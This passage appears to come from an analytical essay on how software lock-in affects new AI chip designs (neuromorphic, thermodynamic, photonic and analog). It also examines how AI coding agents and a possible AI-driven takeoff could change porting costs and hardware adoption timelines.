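Abreu and colleagues ran one block of the model on one chip. Their preliminary estimates for the whole model are 41.5 tokens a second and 0.405 joules per token. Transformers of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, Nvidia's small computer for robots and other devices, reached at most 15.4 tokens a second and used at least 0.72 joules per token. The researchers could not test the same model on the Jetson because the Jetson did not support Triton.

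The same model produced only about 13.5 tokens a second on an H100, but this is a poor measure of what the chip can do. The model's weights take up 740 megabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so its memory would allow about 4,500 tokens a second. The GPU software reached 0.3% of this. The comparison with Loihi 2 also covers one request at a time, which suits Loihi 2 much better than it suits a GPU.

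The model is weak, averaging 39.6% on six tests where guessing would give about 33%. A transformer of the same size with similar training scored 41.1%, and Qwen2-500M, a somewhat larger model with better training, scored 51.1%. Converting the model to Loihi's number formats did not reduce its accuracy, so most of the risk lies in the choice of model.

### Programs that draw random samples

Thermodynamic and other probabilistic computers use randomness in their calculations. A programmer assigns an energy to each possible state of the device, which then settles into low-energy states more often than high-energy ones. If the device has two states, with energies 0 and 1 in suitable units, it ends up in the lower-energy state 73% of the time.

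Hardware that produces random outputs suits programs that need many random samples. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) recommends it for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. But a programmer cannot test an operation on such hardware by running it once. Confirming that an output occurs 73% of the time, to within a percentage point, takes about 8,000 samples. Ordinary frameworks lack a way to describe these devices, so the start-up Extropic has published a separate JAX library, thrml, which *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites.

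*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) divides the work of a diffusion model between a neural network and a probabilistic computer that draws the samples. The samplers it discusses run on reprogrammable digital chips, but some of the largest advantages over GPUs are projections for magnetic devices. These advantages apply only to sampling, so if sampling took 10% of the running time, even an infinitely fast sampler would make the whole model only 1.11 times faster.

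*Generative thermodynamic computing* (2025) proposes removing the neural network as well, so that the device's motion turns noise into an image. That would avoid the limit set by Amdahl's law, but the proposal is a theoretical model. Hardware is at an early stage. Judging by its title, *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (2026) reports the first demonstration of a type that works with continuous values.

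### Which devices face the stronger lock-in?

Devices that need new algorithms probably face stronger lock-in. A photonic or analog multiplier can take over one entry in PyTorch's table, and its users can keep their models. A neuromorphic or thermodynamic computer cannot use most existing models, so *F* in the switching rule includes finding a competitive new model and training it from scratch. The hardware lottery puts any such model at a disadvantage. AI agents can learn an unfamiliar instruction set, but when the algorithm itself is new, they have no correct output to compare their results with.

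There is also a reasonable case for hardware that needs a new algorithm. Laboratories train new models every few months, so a new algorithm need not add much cost if it is ready for a planned training run. AlexNet led most of the ImageNet field to change both algorithm and hardware within a year. A new algorithm can also move the whole job to the new device, rather than only the multiplications. A multiplier that makes a busy server 1.5 times faster loses its lead in 1.4 years if GPUs improve by 35% a year.

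*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes analog machines that run only one fixed model. Such a machine would need hardly any general software. But its owner could not load a better model onto it, so its savings would have to cover its cost before the model became outdated.

AlexNet won because it was far more accurate than its rivals. No neuromorphic or thermodynamic model has had a comparable success, and the model run on Loihi 2 was less accurate than an ordinary transformer of its size. Until that changes, a laboratory would have to accept a worse model to use such hardware. The software obstacles for photonic and analog multipliers are shrinking, but their makers have yet to show that a complete system, including the converters and digital parts, is cheaper to run than a GPU.

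## Software lock-in when AI speeds up AI development

AI agents have become better at porting software because the models behind them have improved. If this continues, lock-in may be weakest during a takeoff, a period in which AI greatly speeds up its own development, and better hardware would also matter most then. More capable AI would make porting cheap, so buyers could use chip designs that would not otherwise have repaid the cost of new software. Some of those chips would be better than GPUs, and developers would use them to train and run still more capable AI.

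### Feedback through chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research institute Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms and training | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
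| Chip technology | Designs better chips and chip-making machines | Weeks to start making a new design, about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist | 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

A feedback loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. In the past, doubling all research on hardware produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect a smaller gain from AI because it can supply the thinking but not the laboratories. The percentages do not account for regulation or conflict. They are based on a companion paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), which is by its own description a rough research note.

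This account barely mentions porting software to new hardware. An appendix lists adapting algorithms to new hardware among the slowest parts of the software loop, but treats it as a minor source of progress. Yet a port that takes 6 to 12 months would be one of the longer delays in the chip technology loop, though a one-month port would hardly matter.

The 12-month figure assumes chips no better than today's. If each new chip did ten times as much work, a tenth as many would match all existing computing capacity, and factories that switched over completely could make them in about five weeks. But factories can start on a new design within weeks only if it suits their existing machines. A photonic or analog device that needs new materials or equipment would take much longer.

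### More designs that pay

Cheap porting helps buyers more than it helps chip designers. In the first example of the switching rule, cutting the porting cost from $100 million to $1 million lowers the break-even point from $300 million to $3 million in yearly spending. Thousands of companies, rather than only the largest, could then consider the chip.

The chip's maker still has to pay for the design. If the design costs $500 million and the software $100 million, cutting the software cost to $1 million lowers the total by only 17%. Many more designs would be profitable only if AI also made chip design cheaper. Davidson and colleagues expect this to happen later than AI automates software, because chip engineers pass on much of their knowledge in person, their tasks vary more, and many of their experiments are physical.

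A greater variety of chips also means more code to check. Hammond and colleagues, who built Meta's TritorX, expect AI to write more kernels than people can review, especially in data centres with several generations of several kinds of chip. They conclude that checking must also be automated.

### Agents work for Nvidia too

According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), Nvidia vice-president Ankit Patel told Business Insider that the company uses coding agents to develop CUDA faster and test it on a larger scale. Nvidia also offers a server that gives customers' agents current CUDA documentation and examples.

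In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested how much an agent could improve a kernel that experts had already tuned. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked on attention for the B200 for seven days without human help. It explored over 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. On causal attention, where each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, the resulting kernel was 0.4–3.5% faster than Nvidia's cuDNN and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without that restriction, it was no faster on shorter texts. The agent then took about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to another common form of attention.

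*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reports gains of a similar size. On Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, its agent's attention kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the fastest alternative. On Blackwell GPUs they averaged 1.07 times, but they were the fastest in only 63 of 124 cases.

Agents can help a challenger more than Nvidia, because they gain most where the existing kernels are poor, as Huang and colleagues found. Suppose a new chip has twice the performance of Nvidia's on paper, but its software achieves only half of that. If agents raise that share to 80% and make Nvidia's kernels 7% faster, the new chip goes from matching Nvidia's to performing about 1.5 times as well.

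Nvidia can still speed up a whole system by more than the gains on a single kernel suggest. Computer Weekly's *CUDA at 20* reports that 400 Nvidia engineers made DeepSeek-R1 four times as fast on the same machines in four months, using 38 optimisations and a 4-bit number format. If AI agents let Nvidia do this within weeks for every new model, a challenger would need equally good agents just to keep up.

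People in the industry disagree about whether coding agents will help Nvidia or its rivals more, and the three cited here all sell AI software. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* reports a claim by Jeremy Nixon, founder of the start-up Infinity, that his team used agents to rebuild CUDA-like software for the chip company d-Matrix in about 10 hours. The claim is weak evidence without figures for the software's speed and reliability. Chris Lattner calls the excitement about agents "very overblown", since writing code is a small part of the job. Bing Xu, who left Nvidia in April 2026 to found a software company, considers verification the main bottleneck and thinks CUDA has the best tools for it.

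### Too few chips to test on

Agents also need chips to test their code on. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD's engineers complained most about a lack of stable GPU clusters for development and automated tests. An engineer working on models that run across several machines used to need a couple of machines, but can now run dozens of agents, each of which can start dozens more.

AMD was adding 2,000 GPUs that month and 6,000 later in the year, but would still have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have. Those 8,000 GPUs fill 1,000 machines. If each agent needs two machines to itself, an engineer with 25 agents needs 50, so the new machines are enough for only 20 engineers. Agents can share machines, but then they have to wait for one another.

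AMD could keep more of the GPUs it makes by selling fewer, but a company with only three prototypes doesn't have that option. AMD's newest chip, the MI455X, was similarly scarce in July. Programmers had run four models with the serving engine vLLM on a simulator and early chips, and the results were unstable. The developers of SGLang, another serving engine, published a nightly version for the chip without testing it, because they had no MI455X.

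Simulators run on ordinary computers, so every agent can have one. TritorX covered about as many operators with a simulator as it did in one run on real chips. Gao and colleagues cite a compiler for the research accelerator Gemmini that was generated from the chip's circuit design with a tool called TensorLift. On seven tasks, the compiler's kernels were about 1% faster than the official handwritten ones. The maker of a digital chip could therefore have much of its software ready before the factory delivers any chips.

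Simulators are too slow for larger tests. A simulator that takes 10,000 times as long as the chip would run a one-millisecond kernel in ten seconds, but would need about a week to simulate one minute of a server's work. Separate tools such as DynoSim model how a service behaves across many machines. Shan and colleagues expect AMD's shortage to get worse without such tools.

Even a simulation of one kernel on an analog device is only as accurate as the measurements it uses. Measuring three prototypes isn't enough to predict how much a million factory-made chips will differ from one another.

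### Work that AI shortens less

Agents can write and test thousands of versions of a kernel or compiler in parallel. They can also redesign a model quickly, but developers then have to train it, which takes about three months for a leading model.

Chip manufacturing is harder to speed up. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, typically spends about three months in the factory. A company that finds a fault in its first chips therefore waits at least that long for corrected ones. AI may reduce the number of attempts by finding faults in simulation, but it affects the length of each attempt much less.

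Reliability tests need many chips or a lot of time. To be 95% confident that a chip fails less than once in five years on average, engineers need about 15 chip-years of operation without a failure. With 100 chips this takes 55 days, and with 10 it takes a year and a half. Neither test would reveal a part that wears out after three years, though engineers can speed up some kinds of wear by running chips hot.

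Factories take years to build. Davidson and colleagues think AI could eventually shorten that time, and they describe a scenario in which a few months of software progress improves technology enough to reduce delays in making chips. AI would have to improve physical processes as well as code for this to happen.

### A three-year timeline

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a better device today, and mass production begins three years later. Porting software to it takes 12 months without AI agents and one month with them. Existing hardware improves by 35% a year, the new device does not improve, and buyers switch as soon as the device and its software are ready.

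| When porting starts | Porting time | Ready after | What remains of a 3-fold lead | What remains of a 20-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once mass production begins | 12 months | 48 months | Nothing | 6.0-fold |
| Once mass production begins | 1 month | 37 months | 1.2-fold | 7.9-fold |
| At least a year earlier, on prototypes or simulators | 12 months or 1 month | 36 months | 1.2-fold | 8.1-fold |

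Agents make porting twelve times faster, but they shorten the total wait by at most 23%. If programmers can start a year before mass production, agents don't shorten the wait at all. When the 20-fold device arrives, it provides a jump worth about six years of progress in the slowest case and seven in the others. Agents matter more for the threefold device because, in the slowest case, it is already worse than existing hardware by the time it is ready.

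The timeline leaves out AI's effect on existing hardware. If AI helped Nvidia double its price-performance every year, the new device's 20-fold lead would shrink to 2.5-fold in three years, however quickly agents ported the software. A takeoff could erode the advantage of a device that takes years to manufacture, unless AI improved that device equally fast.

Cheap porting would still make the eventual switch to new hardware more abrupt. Small buyers could afford to port their own software instead of waiting for a large buyer to publish its kernels, so the speed of the switch would depend mainly on how fast factories could increase production.

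### Is new hardware worth the trouble?

Fast software progress on existing chips gives developers a reason to put off new hardware. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to work first on the improvements that take effect soonest, which are mostly in software, and to turn to chips as those improvements run out. Nvidia made DeepSeek-R1 run four times as fast in four months, a gain that would take 4.6 years if it came from hardware improving at 35% a year.

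Rapid progress also makes any one hardware jump less important. Davidson and colleagues measure AI progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with gains in software efficiency, and cite an estimate that it has grown tenfold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold improvement in hardware equals 1.3 years of AI progress. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson has estimated that automated research would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. With three years in one, effective compute would grow 1,000-fold that year, and the 20-fold improvement would equal about five months of progress at the faster rate, though it would still be a ten-year jump in price-performance.

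However, some software progress helps new chips as much as existing ones. A faster CUDA kernel helps only Nvidia's customers, but a better training algorithm often helps on any chip. When it does, a new chip keeps its relative advantage.

Computing would also be more valuable if AI did most of the research, because both the AI researchers and their experiments run on chips. Suppose a laboratory therefore raises its yearly spending on computing from $1 billion to $10 billion. By the switching rule, a device with a 1.5-fold advantage would then save it about $3.3 billion a year instead of $0.33 billion, while agents would make porting cheaper. If factories are already making as many GPUs as they can, a device that gets more computing out of each wafer is worth even more, because the laboratory can't get the same computing by ordering more GPUs.

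Which of these arguments matters more depends on when the device will be available. A laboratory that expects three years' worth of progress in the next twelve months has little reason to finance a device that will take three years to manufacture, but good reason to adopt one that is already in production and needs only a month of porting. Weaker lock-in therefore helps AMD's GPUs and other chips already on sale much more than photonic or analog processors that exist only as prototypes.
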